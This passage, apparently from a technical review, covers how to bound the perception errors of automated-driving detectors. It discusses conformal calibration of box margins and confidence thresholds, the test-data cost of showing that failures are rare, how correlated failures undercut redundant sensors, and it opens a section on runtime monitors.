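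Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, used a separate margin for each edge of the box in aircraft landing. The landing system crops the image to the predicted box and then looks for the runway's corners, so the box has to contain the whole runway. Before calibration, the two detectors scored 97 and 98 out of 100 on the standard accuracy measure, but only about 1 when a box had to contain the whole runway to count as correct. Calibration raised this stricter score to between 53 and 57, with average margins of 7 to 12 pixels per edge. However, the target was for only 70 per cent of runways to be fully contained, and about a quarter still extended beyond their boxes.

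Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction*, compared fixed margins with margins that grow when the detector's estimated uncertainty about an edge is high. They allowed each of the four edges a 10 per cent error rate, so their guarantee for the whole box is only 60 per cent. On KITTI, a set of road scenes, the adaptive margins raised the average IoU between the enlarged and true boxes from 0.75 to 0.80, but coverage fell from 75 to 72 per cent.

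| Test data | Guaranteed coverage | Achieved coverage | Average growth of box sides | IoU of enlarged and true box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French railway signals (single score) | 90% | 92–99% | 1.33–1.81 times | – |
| Runways | 70% | 74–77% | 1.11–1.16 times | – |
| KITTI | 60% | 71–75% | – | 0.75–0.80 |
| BDD100K (US road scenes) | 60% | 71–74% | – | 0.43–0.47 |
| CODA (unusual road scenes) | 60% | 69–72% | – | 0.45–0.51 |

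All of these results meet their guarantees. The CODA result also shows that a guarantee can hold when the detector's training data differs from the calibration data. Ries and colleagues used a detector trained on BDD100K but calibrated and tested it on random parts of CODA, so the test boxes still resembled the calibration boxes.

The margins are small compared with the proved ones because up to 1 box in 10 is allowed to fail. The railway study accepted predicted boxes with an IoU as low as 0.3, for which the worst-case factor is 5.67.

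These railway figures also leave out every signal the detector missed. The YOLOv5m detector had the smallest margins, and Andéol and colleagues attribute this to the fact that it drew few boxes, most of them accurate. A detector that misses the difficult signals therefore needs a smaller margin than one that finds them but draws their boxes badly.

### A budget for missed objects

*Conformal risk control* extends the method to other kinds of error, including misses. Developers can use it to choose the detector's confidence threshold. For each calibration image they compute a loss between 0 and 1, in this case the share of labelled objects without a matching box above the threshold. If an image shows four pedestrians and the detector finds three, the loss is 0.25. The developers average the loss over all *n* images, and choose the highest threshold *t* at which the mean loss *R(t)* satisfies

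$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,R(t)+\frac{1}{n+1}\;\leq\;\alpha$$

The expected share of missed objects in a new image is then at most *α*.

With 99 calibration images and a budget of 10 per cent, the condition is 0.99 × *R(t)* + 0.01 ≤ 0.1, so the mean loss may be at most about 9.1 per cent. Suppose the detector misses 15 per cent of the objects at a threshold of 0.5, 9.5 per cent at 0.4 and 8 per cent at 0.3. Only 0.3 meets the condition. The loss at 0.4 is within the 10 per cent budget but above the 9.1 per cent limit, which is lower than the budget because it allows for the loss on the new image.

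The second term of the formula provides that room. If the developers had labels for all 100 images, including the new one, they could choose a threshold at which the average loss is at most 0.1. The new image is equally likely to be any of the 100, so its expected loss would also be at most 0.1. Because the developers don't have labels for the new image, the formula assumes that the detector misses everything in it. This assumption can only lower the threshold, and a lower threshold never causes more misses.

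The last step limits which errors the method can control. Lowering the threshold adds boxes, so the number of misses cannot rise, but the share of false alarms among the boxes may go up or down. The standard theorem therefore does not cover the share of false alarms. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes a test on COCO with a loss that combines missed objects and the number of boxes. The standard method exceeded the target of 0.33 in about 48 per cent of random splits of the data. Single splits can exceed the target even when the guarantee is valid, because it applies to the average loss, but the standard theorem gives no guarantee for this loss.

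The budget must also be achievable at the lowest threshold. If the detector draws no box around 15 per cent of objects even then, no threshold will bring the misses down to 10 per cent.

Developers can choose what counts as an error to suit the task. For example, *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) concerns the miss rate of a whole-image alarm, which does not need a box around every flame.

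In the railway study, Andéol and colleagues applied the same formula to the margin and left the confidence threshold at 0.3. This time they counted every signal, including those without a box of their own, because a wide enough margin around one signal can also cover a missed signal beside it. The table shows how many times longer the boxes' sides had to be on average, with margins of a fixed number of pixels. "Fine-tuned" means the researchers had trained the detector further on railway images.

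| Requirement | DiffusionDet | YOLOv5m, fine-tuned | DETR, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| On 90% of images, at least 75% of signals wholly covered | 9.83 | 25.96 | 7.74 |
| On average, 90% of signals wholly covered | 3.22 | 13.06 | 3.36 |
| On average, 90% of signal area covered | 1.56 | 12.25 | 2.16 |

YOLOv5m had needed the smallest margins when only detected signals counted, but it now needed the largest. Without fine-tuning, YOLOv5m and DETR could not meet the budget however large the margin, because they drew no box to enlarge on too many images. DiffusionDet and the fine-tuned YOLOv5m came close to the target on the test images. The fine-tuned DETR left an average of 12 per cent uncovered instead of 10, which can happen in a single split.

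Images without signals count as zero loss. If half the images had no signals, a 10 per cent limit on the average loss over all images would allow an average loss of 20 per cent on the images with signals. A project therefore has to say which images it averages over.

### Calibrating the threshold and the margin together

With a fixed threshold, two detectors could not meet the railway budget. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) therefore calibrates the threshold first, then the margin and a set of possible classes for the remaining boxes.

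Both stages use the same calibration images, and the standard theorem does not cover a margin that depends on a threshold chosen from the same data. Computing two thresholds solves this. The system uses the cautious one on the road, and the margin is calibrated with a slightly higher one, which comes from the same formula without the allowance for the new image. The higher threshold keeps fewer boxes, so the margin has to be at least as large as it would be with the cautious threshold.

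They used 2,500 COCO images for calibration and another 2,500 for testing. The budgets were 2 per cent for missing boxes, 5 per cent for position and 5 per cent for class. For DETR, the best combinations of settings came close to these budgets:

- **Number of boxes:** 1.8 per cent of the boxes were missing, with an average of 18.9 boxes kept per image.
- **Position, counting uncovered area:** the error was 5.1 per cent, and the sides of the boxes became 1.06 times as long.
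- **Position, counting every object not wholly covered:** the error was 4.9 per cent, and the sides became 1.58 times as long.

Other combinations of settings produced boxes as large as the image.

The first stage only compares the number of boxes with the number of objects, so the 2 per cent is not a miss rate in the usual sense. For an image showing ten pedestrians, ten boxes on empty pavement would give a loss of zero. The position stage partly corrects for this by matching each object to a box and counting what that box fails to cover. The method does not limit false alarms at any stage.

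Calibration can hide a software fault, as a later attempt to reproduce these results illustrates. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) repeated four of the published runs with the detector YOLOv8x. They got similar error rates, but their boxes needed much less enlargement. In one run the sides grew by a factor of 1.24, compared with the published 4.54. They traced the difference to the official software, which misplaces boxes when it processes several images of different sizes together. Processing eight images at a time lowered the detector's accuracy score from 45.1 to 10.7 and, in a smaller test, raised the enlargement factor to 4.70.

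If this explanation is right, the published run met its 10 per cent budget even though its boxes were badly misplaced, because calibration had made the margins large enough to compensate. Achieved coverage alone is therefore a poor measure of a detector's quality, and reports need to include the size of the boxes as well.

### One threshold in fog and at night

Taylor and colleagues then examined the drawbacks of a miss budget in bad weather. They used YOLOv8x as trained on COCO and calibrated only its confidence threshold, with a budget of 20 per cent. An object counted as found if a predicted box from the right group (vehicle, two-wheeler or person) overlapped it with an IoU of at least 0.5.

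The first data set was DAWN, which contains real traffic images in fog, rain, snow and sand. The researchers repeatedly split 889 of these images at random into halves for calibration and testing. With a single threshold for all weather, the detector missed 25.1 per cent of the objects in fog and exceeded the budget there in 98 per cent of 200 splits. The theorem allows this because it applies to the mixture of all four conditions, so a high miss rate in one can be offset by lower rates in the others. With a threshold calibrated separately for each condition, the detector missed 18.8 to 19.4 per cent of the objects in each, with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image.

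Keeping missed objects within the limit caused far more false alarms at night. On BDD100K, a threshold calibrated on clear days missed 28 to 36 per cent of the objects at night. Thresholds calibrated on night images brought the misses back within the limit, but they produced between 43 and 117 false alarms per image. At 30 images a second, 117 per image is about 3,500 false boxes a second, and a planner that treated every box as an obstacle could not drive. Tracking objects over time or comparing the boxes with radar might remove many of them, but the study does not test this.

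This detector could not have met a stricter budget in many of these conditions, because it missed 11 to 18 per cent of the objects even with the threshold at 0.001. Separate thresholds also require the car to identify which condition it is in, and when the researchers tried to recognise the weather from the camera, they could not reliably identify fog.

Since the false alarms are simply whatever the miss budget produces, Taylor and colleagues propose letting the user choose the trade-off directly. The user sets *λ*, the number of false alarms worth accepting to avoid one miss. A second model estimates the probability *p* that a given box contains a real object. Keeping the box causes 1 − *p* false alarms on average, and dropping it causes *p* misses, each of which costs as much as *λ* false alarms. The cheaper choice is to keep the box whenever

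$$p \;\geq\; \frac{1}{1+\lambda}$$

With *λ* = 10, the system keeps every box that has at least a 9.1 per cent chance of being real.

This model was fitted to 21,831 training images from BDD100K. On other BDD100K images, its probabilities were off by about 0.1 percentage points on average. In DAWN's fog they were too low, and 17 per cent of the boxes with probabilities near the 9.1 per cent limit were real. The system would therefore drop some boxes in fog that it should keep. Giving the model more of the detector's outputs as inputs reduced the combined penalty for misses and false alarms by 2.8 per cent on BDD100K and 0.5 per cent on DAWN.

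The thresholds for each weather condition have a statistical guarantee, but the adjustable rule does not have one yet. To guarantee a limit on its misses, the researchers plan to calibrate *λ* separately in each condition with the same formula as before. They also plan a full comparison with ordinary thresholds, which they have not yet done.

### When the conditions change

The BDD100K result shows how a threshold calibrated on clear days can fail at night. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, studied the same problem for lidar, with false detections instead of misses. They trained several copies of the detector PointPillars and rejected a detection if the copies disagreed about the box or had little confidence in it. They used a method called Learn then Test to choose a rejection threshold that kept the average share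 of accepted detections in a frame that were wrong below a limit. The method keeps to the limit with a stated probability over the choice of calibration data, which is a stronger guarantee than one that holds only on average over possible calibration sets.

When reused unchanged, some thresholds chosen for nearby cars exceeded the limit for distant ones, and some chosen in clear weather exceeded it in rain. The usual score for how well uncertainty separates right from wrong detections did not fall in rain, so developers who checked only that score would have missed the problem.

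Some thresholds stayed within the limit after the change, but they rejected most of the correct detections. A threshold that rejects every detection would meet any limit, so Patel and Jung also report the share of correct detections that remain.

All of these findings treat each lidar frame as independent, but frames from one recording show much the same scene. When the researchers counted whole recordings instead, KITTI and nuScenes had too few to show either that any target limit was met or that any transferred threshold exceeded its limit. A calibration set with thousands of images may therefore contain very little independent evidence.

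### Easy images and hard ones

Even when conditions stay the same, the guarantee limits only the average miss rate across images. Suppose the detector misses 5 per cent of the objects in 95 per cent of images and every object in the remaining 5 per cent of images. The average miss rate is 9.75 per cent, which is within a limit of 10 per cent. The guarantee therefore holds even if the person in the dark coat is in one of the images where the detector misses everything.

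Andéol and colleagues point out that no method can guarantee a low error rate for each individual image without further assumptions. *ReCIRC* (2026) partly addresses this problem. It estimates how the error rate depends on the threshold for each kind of image, and uses these estimates to set a more cautious threshold for hard images. The guarantee on the average error rate holds even if the estimates are poor, but the improvement on hard images depends on how good they are.

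Developers can instead set a separate budget for each class of object or each condition, as Taylor and colleagues did for weather. Each group then needs enough calibration data of its own. With a budget of 2 per cent and 49 calibration images, the term 1/(*n* + 1) equals the whole budget, so the detector must not miss any object in those images. *Macro Mondrian Conformal Risk Control* (2026) describes how a factory inspection system can stay within its average budget and never catch a rare defect. But separate thresholds for rare defects give results too vague to use. As a compromise, the paper describes controlling an average over groups of defects, with more weight on the severe ones.

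### From images to encounters

The budgets for misses or missing boxes in these studies range from 2 to 20 per cent per image. An acceptance criterion of one violation in 10,000 relevant inputs is 200 to 2,000 times stricter.

The budgets also do not limit how misses cluster. Suppose every pedestrian is in view for four seconds, or 120 images. A detector that misses each pedestrian in two or three of those images has a miss rate of about 2 per cent. A detector that misses one pedestrian in fifty for all 120 images, and finds the others in every image, has about the same miss rate.

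Developers could calibrate on whole encounters instead. The loss would be 1 if a pedestrian stays undetected for longer than the planner can tolerate, and 0 otherwise. This matches the hazard much better, but the formula requires a great deal of data. For a budget of 1 in 10,000, developers need at least 9,999 independent, labelled encounters if there are no failures, and at least 19,999 if there is one. They would need a separate set of this size for each condition with its own threshold, such as fog or night.

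Andéol and colleagues thought conformal prediction alone was unlikely to reach sufficiently low risk levels. They recommended larger data sets, better detectors and methods designed for the particular application, and noted that calibration cannot replace careful training of the detector.

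## Redundant networks and sensors: calculated and measured benefit

Redundant detectors can reach very low failure rates together even when none is good enough individually. If two detectors each miss 1 pedestrian in 1,000 and their misses are independent, both miss only 1 pedestrian in a million. But networks that do the same task tend to make many of the same mistakes, and even a weak correlation between their mistakes removes most of the calculated benefit.

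### The cost of showing that failures are rare

Suppose a detector passes *N* independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate were *p*, the probability of such a run would be (1 − *p*) to the power *N*. Testers can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below *p* once this probability has fallen to 5 per cent, which takes

$$N \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{p} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

tests. A limit of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests without a failure, and a limit of 1 in a million takes 3 million. A single failure along the way raises the number to about 4.7/*p*.

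In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) calculated how this would affect fatal accidents on German roads. Their calculation for the most favourable case has four steps.

1. In 2019, German traffic killed 4.0 people per billion kilometres, or one per 250 million kilometres.
2. An automated car should be ten times safer, and perception errors may account for half of the remaining risk. Perception may then cause one death in 5 billion kilometres.
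3. At 95 per cent confidence, the test has to cover 15 billion kilometres without such a failure.
4. Consecutive images show nearly the same scene, so one labelled image every 10 metres is enough. That makes 1.5 trillion images.

At five minutes per image and the German minimum wage, labelling would cost 1.16 trillion euros, a third of Germany's economic output that year. The least favourable assumptions give a total of 23,000 trillion images. The researchers chose some of the factors roughly, including the tenfold safety margin, but even a tenth of the best-case total would be 150 billion labelled images.

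### What independence would save

Suppose the car has two channels, each of which detects pedestrians on its own, and brakes if either reports one. It fails only when both miss. If each channel misses with probability *p* and the misses are independent, both miss with probability *p* × *p*, so each channel can miss far more often than the car as a whole.

To keep joint failures below one in 5 billion kilometres, each of two independent channels may fail about once in 71,000 kilometres, because 71,000 squared is roughly 5 billion. Testers need 97.5 per cent confidence in each channel to have 95 per cent confidence in both. This takes about 261,000 kilometres without a failure, or 26 million images, per channel. With separate test images for each channel, the total is 52 million, about 29,000 times fewer than for the direct test. Three independent channels would need 1.5 million.

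The saving disappears quickly when the channels share errors. The usual measure is the correlation *ρ* between their failures, which is 0 if the failures are independent and 1 if the channels always fail together. For two channels with the same failure rate,

$$P(\text{both fail}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p) \;\approx\; \rho p + p^2$$

The table applies this to two channels that each miss 1 pedestrian in 1,000.

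| Correlation | Probability that both miss | One joint miss per | Chance that the second channel also misses what the first has missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 1,000,000 pedestrians | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 0.000011 | 91,000 pedestrians | 1.1% |
| 0.6 | 0.0006 | 1,700 pedestrians | 60% |

Even a correlation of 0.01 makes joint misses eleven times as frequent as they would be if the channels failed independently. At 0.6, the second channel still prevents 40 per cent of the first one's misses, which is useful on the road but far short of a thousandfold improvement. In the German example, a correlation of 0.01 raises the size of the best-case test from 52 million images to 36.9 billion.

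Correlation also matters more as the channels get better. Reducing *p* by a factor of 100 makes the *p*² term 10,000 times smaller but the *ρp* term only 100 times smaller. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022), which used driving data from German motorways, found that a car needs a perception error rate below 1 in 100,000 to average a million hours between collisions. Two independent channels could reach that figure with error rates of 0.3 per cent each. With a correlation of 0.01, each would need an error rate of 0.09 per cent. With a correlation of 0.6, each would need 0.0017 per cent, which is close to the 0.001 per cent that a single channel would need on its own.

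### Proving that a correlation is low

Gottschalk and colleagues show that establishing a low correlation first and then testing the channels separately takes almost as many tests as testing the pair directly. The uncertainty of a measured correlation shrinks with the square root of the number of tests. For the channels in the table, the *p*² term matters only if the correlation is no larger than about 0.001. Even if the true value is exactly zero, showing this with 95 per cent confidence takes about 2.7 million images processed by both channels. Testing the pair directly for a joint failure rate of 1 in a million takes 3 million.

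More modest claims have the same problem. To show that the second channel catches at least 90 per cent of the first one's misses, the project needs 29 misses by the first channel, all of them caught by the second. At one miss per 1,000 images, that takes 29,000 images. The result limits joint misses to 1 in 10,000, which a direct test could show with 30,000 images. Dependence between good channels can be detected only through joint failures, which are too rare to observe.

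The two channels must also process the same scenes at the same moments. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) gives an example of two sensors whose main error directions are at right angles, so their errors look unrelated even though one component is 90 per cent correlated. Separate test reports for a camera and a lidar, however detailed, therefore cannot show whether the two fail together.

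### Fusion and voting

Redundancy can mean several networks on one sensor, one network on each of several sensors, or several networks on each. Running several networks on the same camera image is the cheapest option, but none of them can detect a pedestrian who isn't visible in that image.

Engineers who use more than one sensor must also decide at what stage to combine the data. *SoK* (2026) defines *early fusion* as merging raw or low-level data before extracting features, for example by projecting lidar points onto the camera image. In *late fusion*, each channel makes its own detections and the system combines those. Early fusion lets a network detect an object from a faint outline and a few lidar points that would not be enough separately. But it leaves no independent channels to test, so the p-squared calculation doesn't apply. It can also make the network dependent on every sensor.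 *MetaBEV* (2023) notes that designs which closely tie camera and lidar features can fail when one sensor is missing.

Late fusion needs a rule for disagreements. Cheng, Gulati and Yan (2019), in *Architecting Dependable Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems*, list simple logical rules along with weighted scores and methods that combine probabilities. A logical OR keeps an object if any channel reports it, and an AND keeps it only if all do. Both are special cases of *k-out-of-n* voting, in which at least *k* of *n* channels have to report the object. Take three independent channels that each miss 1 per cent of pedestrians and each report a false pedestrian in 1 per cent of empty scenes:

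| Votes needed | Pedestrians missed | Empty scenes with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 0.0001% | 2.97% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| 3 of 3 | 2.97% | 0.0001% |

Requiring only one vote to report a pedestrian gives the fewest misses but nearly triples the false alarms compared with a single channel. Requiring two votes reduces both misses and falsealarms, because an error in one channel alone can neither hide a pedestrian nor stop the car.

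The BMW framework described in *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* includes an illustrative calculation for two-out-of-three voting. A camera, a lidar and a radar encounter the same 1,000 pedestrians and miss 0, 1 and 2 of them respectively. Allowing for the small sample, the engineers estimate the miss rates at 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002. If the sensors fail independently, at least two of them miss the same pedestrian about once in 90,000 encounters. A direct test would need about 100,000 successful stops to support the same estimate, about 100 times the number of encounters used in the calculation.

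In the framework, independence is an assumption for a "first analysis", and the calculated failure rate depends heavily on it. If just the two weaker sensors had a correlation of 0.1, the system would fail about once in 4,000 encounters. The test of 1,000 encounters would probably not reveal this, because it would contain only 0.25 joint misses on average.

Counting votes works for yes-or-no questions, but three estimates of where a lane runs may all differ slightly. For such cases, Mobileye, a supplier of driver assistance systems, describes a primary system, a fallback and a "guardian" that checks the primary's estimate. The car uses the primary if the guardian accepts it and the fallback otherwise. A wrong result requires at least two of the three to fail, so the error rate is again proportional to the square of the individual rates if the failures are independent.

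### Shared errors on small images

Gottschalk and colleagues tested whether networks fail independently when developers try to make them different. They used EMNIST, a set of handwritten letters, and CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. They varied whether the two simple networks in each pair shared training images, architecture and the method of setting initial weights. They trained every combination ten times.

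| Training images | EMNIST: correlation | EMNIST: average accuracy | CIFAR10: correlation | CIFAR10: average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same for both networks | 0.71 | 91% | 0.73–0.74 | 72% |
| Separate | 0.57–0.58 | 90% | 0.65–0.66 | 66% |

Only using separate training images changed the correlation much. A different architecture or initialisation changed it by about 0.01 at most. Even with all three different, the formula above implies that two letter-recognition networks, each wrong on about 10 per cent of images, were both wrong on roughly 6 per cent, compared with 1 per cent if their errors were independent.

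The researchers then sorted the images by how uncertain the networks were. On the most uncertain eighth, the correlation fell to about 0.25 for networks trained on separate data. On the images where the networks were most confident, it was 1.0 or just below. The networks almost always shared the few errors they made with high confidence, so adding a second network would seldom have revealed them. Some of these errors may be labelling mistakes, since a wrong label causes two correct networks to both be counted as wrong.

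Training the networks to make different errors helped only slightly. The researchers added a penalty to discourage each network from repeating the other's wrong answers. With two networks trained on letters, a moderate penalty reduced the correlation to about 0.5 and raised their combined accuracy by almost one percentage point, from 93.5 per cent. However, a network can easily make different errors from its partner by making more errors overall. Stronger penalties pushed the correlation below 0.3, but the average accuracy of the individual networks fell from 91 to about 72 per cent. Another penalty produced negative correlations but improved the combined result less than the first one did.

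Giving the networks different inputs had a larger effect. Using 3D-MNIST, a set of three-dimensional versions of handwritten digits, the researchers showed each of five networks the digit from a different angle, as a simple stand-in for different sensors. The average correlation was about 0.25, compared with 0.67 for five letter networks that received the same image. The next table shows how often at least *k* of the five ordinarily trained networks were right. The values for independent networks follow from average accuracies of 91 per cent for letters and 75 per cent for digits.

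| Networks that are right | Letters, same image | Letters, if independent | Digits, different views | Digits, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 5 | 96% | over 99.99% | 97% | 99.9% |
| At least 2 of 5 | 94% | 99.97% | 92% | 98% |
| At least 3 of 5 | 92% | 99% | 82% | 90% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 90% | 93% | 65% | 63% |
| All 5 | 85% | 62% | 39% | 24% |

For letters, a majority of the five networks was right on 92 per cent of images, hardly more often than a single network. All five were wrong on the same 4 per cent of letters, and no voting rule can correct those errors. The digit networks were much less accurate individually but gained far more from voting. A majority was right on 82 per cent of images, compared with 75 per cent for the average network.

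A correlation of 0.25 would still reduce the amount of test data needed by less than a factor of ten. In the digit experiment, penalizing shared errors lowered the correlation to 0.15, but some of the networks then classified only a fifth of the images correctly. The researchers call their results preliminary and do not apply them directly to cameras, lidar and radar. The experiments on small pictures of letters, animals and digits show that errors are not automatically independent, but they do not measure how often physically different sensors miss the same pedestrian.

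### Several detectors on simulated streets

Software engineers have long used *N-version programming*, in which separate teams write programs for the same task and the system compares the results. *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity* (2014) reviews research on the method, including a study that found it worthwhile largely because nobody can reliably write one really good version. N-version machine learning applies the same idea to trained models.

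Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, applied it to vehicle detection in the simulator CARLA. They ran seven detectors on 2,000 images from a simulated car's front camera. For every pair, they calculated the share of objects (real vehicles and false alarms) on which both detectors were wrong and the share on which at least one was. The average of these two shares is the pair's average error rate. If the detectors' errors were independent, the share on which both were wrong would be at most the square of that rate. The last column gives the correlation between their errors, estimated from the same two shares by assuming that both detectors have the same error rate.

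| Pair of detectors | Both wrong | Both wrong if independent (at most) | Implied correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS and SSD | 7.1% | 3.9% | 0.2 |
| YOLOv8n and FCOS | 7.8% | 3.0% | 0.3 |
| RetinaNet and FCOS | 8.7% | 2.8% | 0.4 |
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n | 14.5% | 3.6% | 0.7 |
| SSD and YOLOv5n | 15.8% | 5.2% | 0.6 |

All 21 pairs of detectors share more errors than independent detectors would. The three YOLO models share many errors, so adding a second YOLO model to the first helps little. Using detectors from different families does not guarantee less overlap, since SSD and YOLOv5n share the most errors of any pair.

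One possible common cause is the backbone, the part of a detector that turns the image into features. Developers often start from a published, pretrained backbone, and any condition it represents badly may cause errors in every detector built on it. RetinaNet and FCOS both use a ResNet-50 backbone here, yet they share fewer errors than the YOLO models do. The experiment was not designed to separate the effect of the backbone from that of the rest of the detector, so it neither confirms nor rules out this explanation.

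These figures probably understate the overlap in misses. If only one detector reports a vehicle that doesn't exist, the measure counts the other as correct on that "object", which makes the pair look more diverse. The system also needs a way to determine which detector is right before it can benefit from the diversity. Adding models one at a time reduced the share of objects on which all were wrong from 19.4 per cent with one model to 4.4 per cent with five, but the accuracy of the combined output rose much less. On the standard measure, RetinaNet alone scored 58.8 out of 100 and the best pair scored 59.1. Four detectors scored 60.9 when an object needed two votes. With a fifth, the score under majority voting fell to 55.9.

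Extra cameras made the result worse in a test by Nagao and Machida, who placed five cameras 30 centimetres apart and ran YOLOv8n on each image. All five outputs were wrong for only 9.7 per cent of objects, half the figure for one camera. But the combined score fell from 52.2 to 38.7 when one vote was enough and to 30.8 when all five had to agree. The side cameras saw the same vehicle in a slightly different place, or partly hidden, so their boxes did not match the labels for the central image. A system has to convert the boxes to a common position before it can count votes from different viewpoints, and errors in the conversion affect every vote.

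### The argument from different sensors

Mobileye has made the best-known case that different sensors fail independently enough. Its white paper *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) sets a target of one dangerous perception error in a billion hours and proposes three subsystems that vote on whether a situation is dangerous. It does not require perfect independence. Two subsystems may fail together up to *c* times as often as independent ones would:

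$$P(\text{both fail}) \;\leq\; c\,p^2$$

If every pair meets this condition for both misses and false alarms, the majority makes a dangerous error with probability at most 6*cp*². The white paper concludes that about 100,000 test examples for each subsystem could replace a billion for the whole system.

That conclusion requires *c* to be small, and the white paper gives no value for it. *c* is about 1 + *ρ*/*p*. If each subsystem fails once in 100,000 cases (*p* = 0.00001), a correlation of *ρ* = 0.01 makes *c* about 1,000. Keeping *c* at 2 would require a correlation of 0.00001. "Approximate" independence is therefore an extremely strict condition for subsystems that fail this rarely.

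The white paper gives qualitative reasons to expect that different sensors' errors will not coincide. Bad weather affects cameras but not radar, and stray metal objects confuse radar but not cameras. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but the camera may miss an object, while the lidar may report a ghost because its light reflects off droplets in the air. Since the calculation treats misses and ghosts separately, these errors would not coincide. The white paper adds that a car whose lidar reports danger everywhere will drive slowly, which makes the remaining errors less harmful. The reasoning about fog fails to the extent that fog also makes the lidar miss objects.

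The later version of the argument has two channels, one with only cameras and one with radar and lidar. In *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, written at Intel, then Mobileye's parent company, Weast (2020) gives each channel a target of 10,000 hours between dangerous failures and multiplies the two to get 100 million hours. A fleet of 100 cars could test for the 10,000-hour target within months. Weast contrasts this design with a single channel that fuses all the sensors and may fail when mud covers the front camera.

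This multiplication treats each hour as one trial and every hour as equally difficult. Suppose instead that all failures occur in the 1 per cent of hours with thick fog. Each channel then fails in 1 foggy hour out of 100, which still averages one failure in 10,000 hours. Even if the two channels fail independently of each other in fog, both fail in 1 foggy hour out of 10,000. Over all hours, that is one joint failure in a million, 100 times the rate Weast calculated. This can happen even if the channels share no components and neither causes the other's failure, as long as the same hours are difficult for both.

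Critics questioned the independence assumption early on. Ars Technica's *Intel's Mobileye wants to dominate driverless cars* (2018) accepts that different sensors have different weaknesses but calls complete independence a much bigger leap. It quotes the safety researcher Philip Koopman, who doubted that lidar and radar would be as independent as Mobileye assumed and wanted to see their independence demonstrated in practice. The analyst Sam Abuelsamid pointed out that the software that combines the channels can have its own errors, which testing the channels separately would not find.

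Mobileye still uses the argument, and its description of its safety method defines independence to mean that the probability of a joint miss equals the product of the separate probabilities. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* puts the validation effort at tens of thousands of hours for each channel, compared with hundreds of millions of hours for a system that fuses sensor data early. The company's planned robotaxi service also relies on parallel sensing systems, according to Techtime's *Mobileye to Launch Robotaxi Service, Taking on Waymo and Tesla*. However, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024) write in *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* that, besides achieving a long average time between failures, a developer must also eliminate unreasonable risks.

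### What different sensors still share

Sensors on the same car can fail together for reasons other than the weather. In the dusk example, the parked van hides the lower half of the woman's body from both the camera and the lidar. If the same team labels the training data for both channels and overlooks people in wheelchairs, both networks may learn to ignore them.

*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) considers it reasonable to assume that sensors fail independently in isolated conditions, such as low sun that blinds the camera but doesn't affect the radar. The assumption fails when software freezes or delays the data before fusion, or when the calibration between sensors is off. With a calibration error, each sensor appears healthy, but the system places their detections of the same object in different positions and may fail to match them. These are faults rather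 than output insufficiencies, but they defeat the same redundancy.

Different sensors may not provide the same information. A camera, a lidar and a radar can all detect a lorry, but only the camera can read the colour of a traffic light, so the car has no redundancy for that task. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) calls this "incomplete" redundancy and recommends judging a design by the failure conditions it covers rather than by its number of sensors. For a pedestrian missed at dusk, that would mean checking whether the second channel works in the dark and when half the body is hidden.

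*The Safety Shell* (2023) uses simulations to compare several arrangements of driving channels, in which each channel has its own model of the surroundings. When the same functional insufficiency affected the first two channels, collisions increased in three of the multi-channel designs, although these designs still avoided a crash in some scenarios. A third channel, even one with limited abilities, helped the car to keep driving. The researchers inserted the shared insufficiencies, so the simulations measure the consequences of a joint failure but not how often one occurs.

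To estimate that frequency for real sensors, developers need each channel's output for the same encounters, including many in fog, in rain and at night. They can collect these outputs from a fleet without labels and search them for disagreements, which can also serve as a warning during the drive. But when both channels miss the same pedestrian, their outputs show no disagreement, and only a label, another sensor or a collision will reveal the error.

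## Experiments on monitors that reject inputs or predict misses

A runtime monitor may warn even when a camera and a lidar both miss a pedestrian, because it uses the image itself or values inside the network. Some recent monitors predict a detector's misses far better than chance. On driving data, however, a monitor that catches nearly all the misses can also reject most of the images the detector got right.

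### Score, threshold and reaction

For each image or box, a monitor computes a score and triggers a reaction if the score is on the wrong side of a threshold. Suppose the score measures how unusual an image is, and 95 per cent of ordinary street images score below 4. With the threshold at 4, a strange image that scores 5 triggers the reaction, but so do 5 per cent of ordinary images. Conformal calibration can also provide a threshold with a guaranteed average miss rate.

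The simplest reaction is to discard a suspicious box, which helps against false detections. A miss leaves no box to discard, so the system has to distrust the whole image. It can then slow the car, brake, switch to another sensor or ask the driver to take over. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, found that most research stops at raising the alarm and doesn't specify how the system should react. They point out that handing over to a driver is hazardous when there is little time, and that emergency braking may be unsafe on a motorway. A needless alarm that triggers either reaction can therefore be dangerous.

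Some monitors use simple rules. Ferreira and colleagues describe one that flags objects that flicker, because a real pedestrian does not keep vanishing and reappearing between video frames. Such a rule can reveal a gap in a pedestrian's track, but not a pedestrian the detector has never reported. Most other monitors use a numerical score.

### How the main scores work

**Softmax confidence** comes from the network's output. The network computes a raw number *z* for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into positive shares that add up to 1:

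$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

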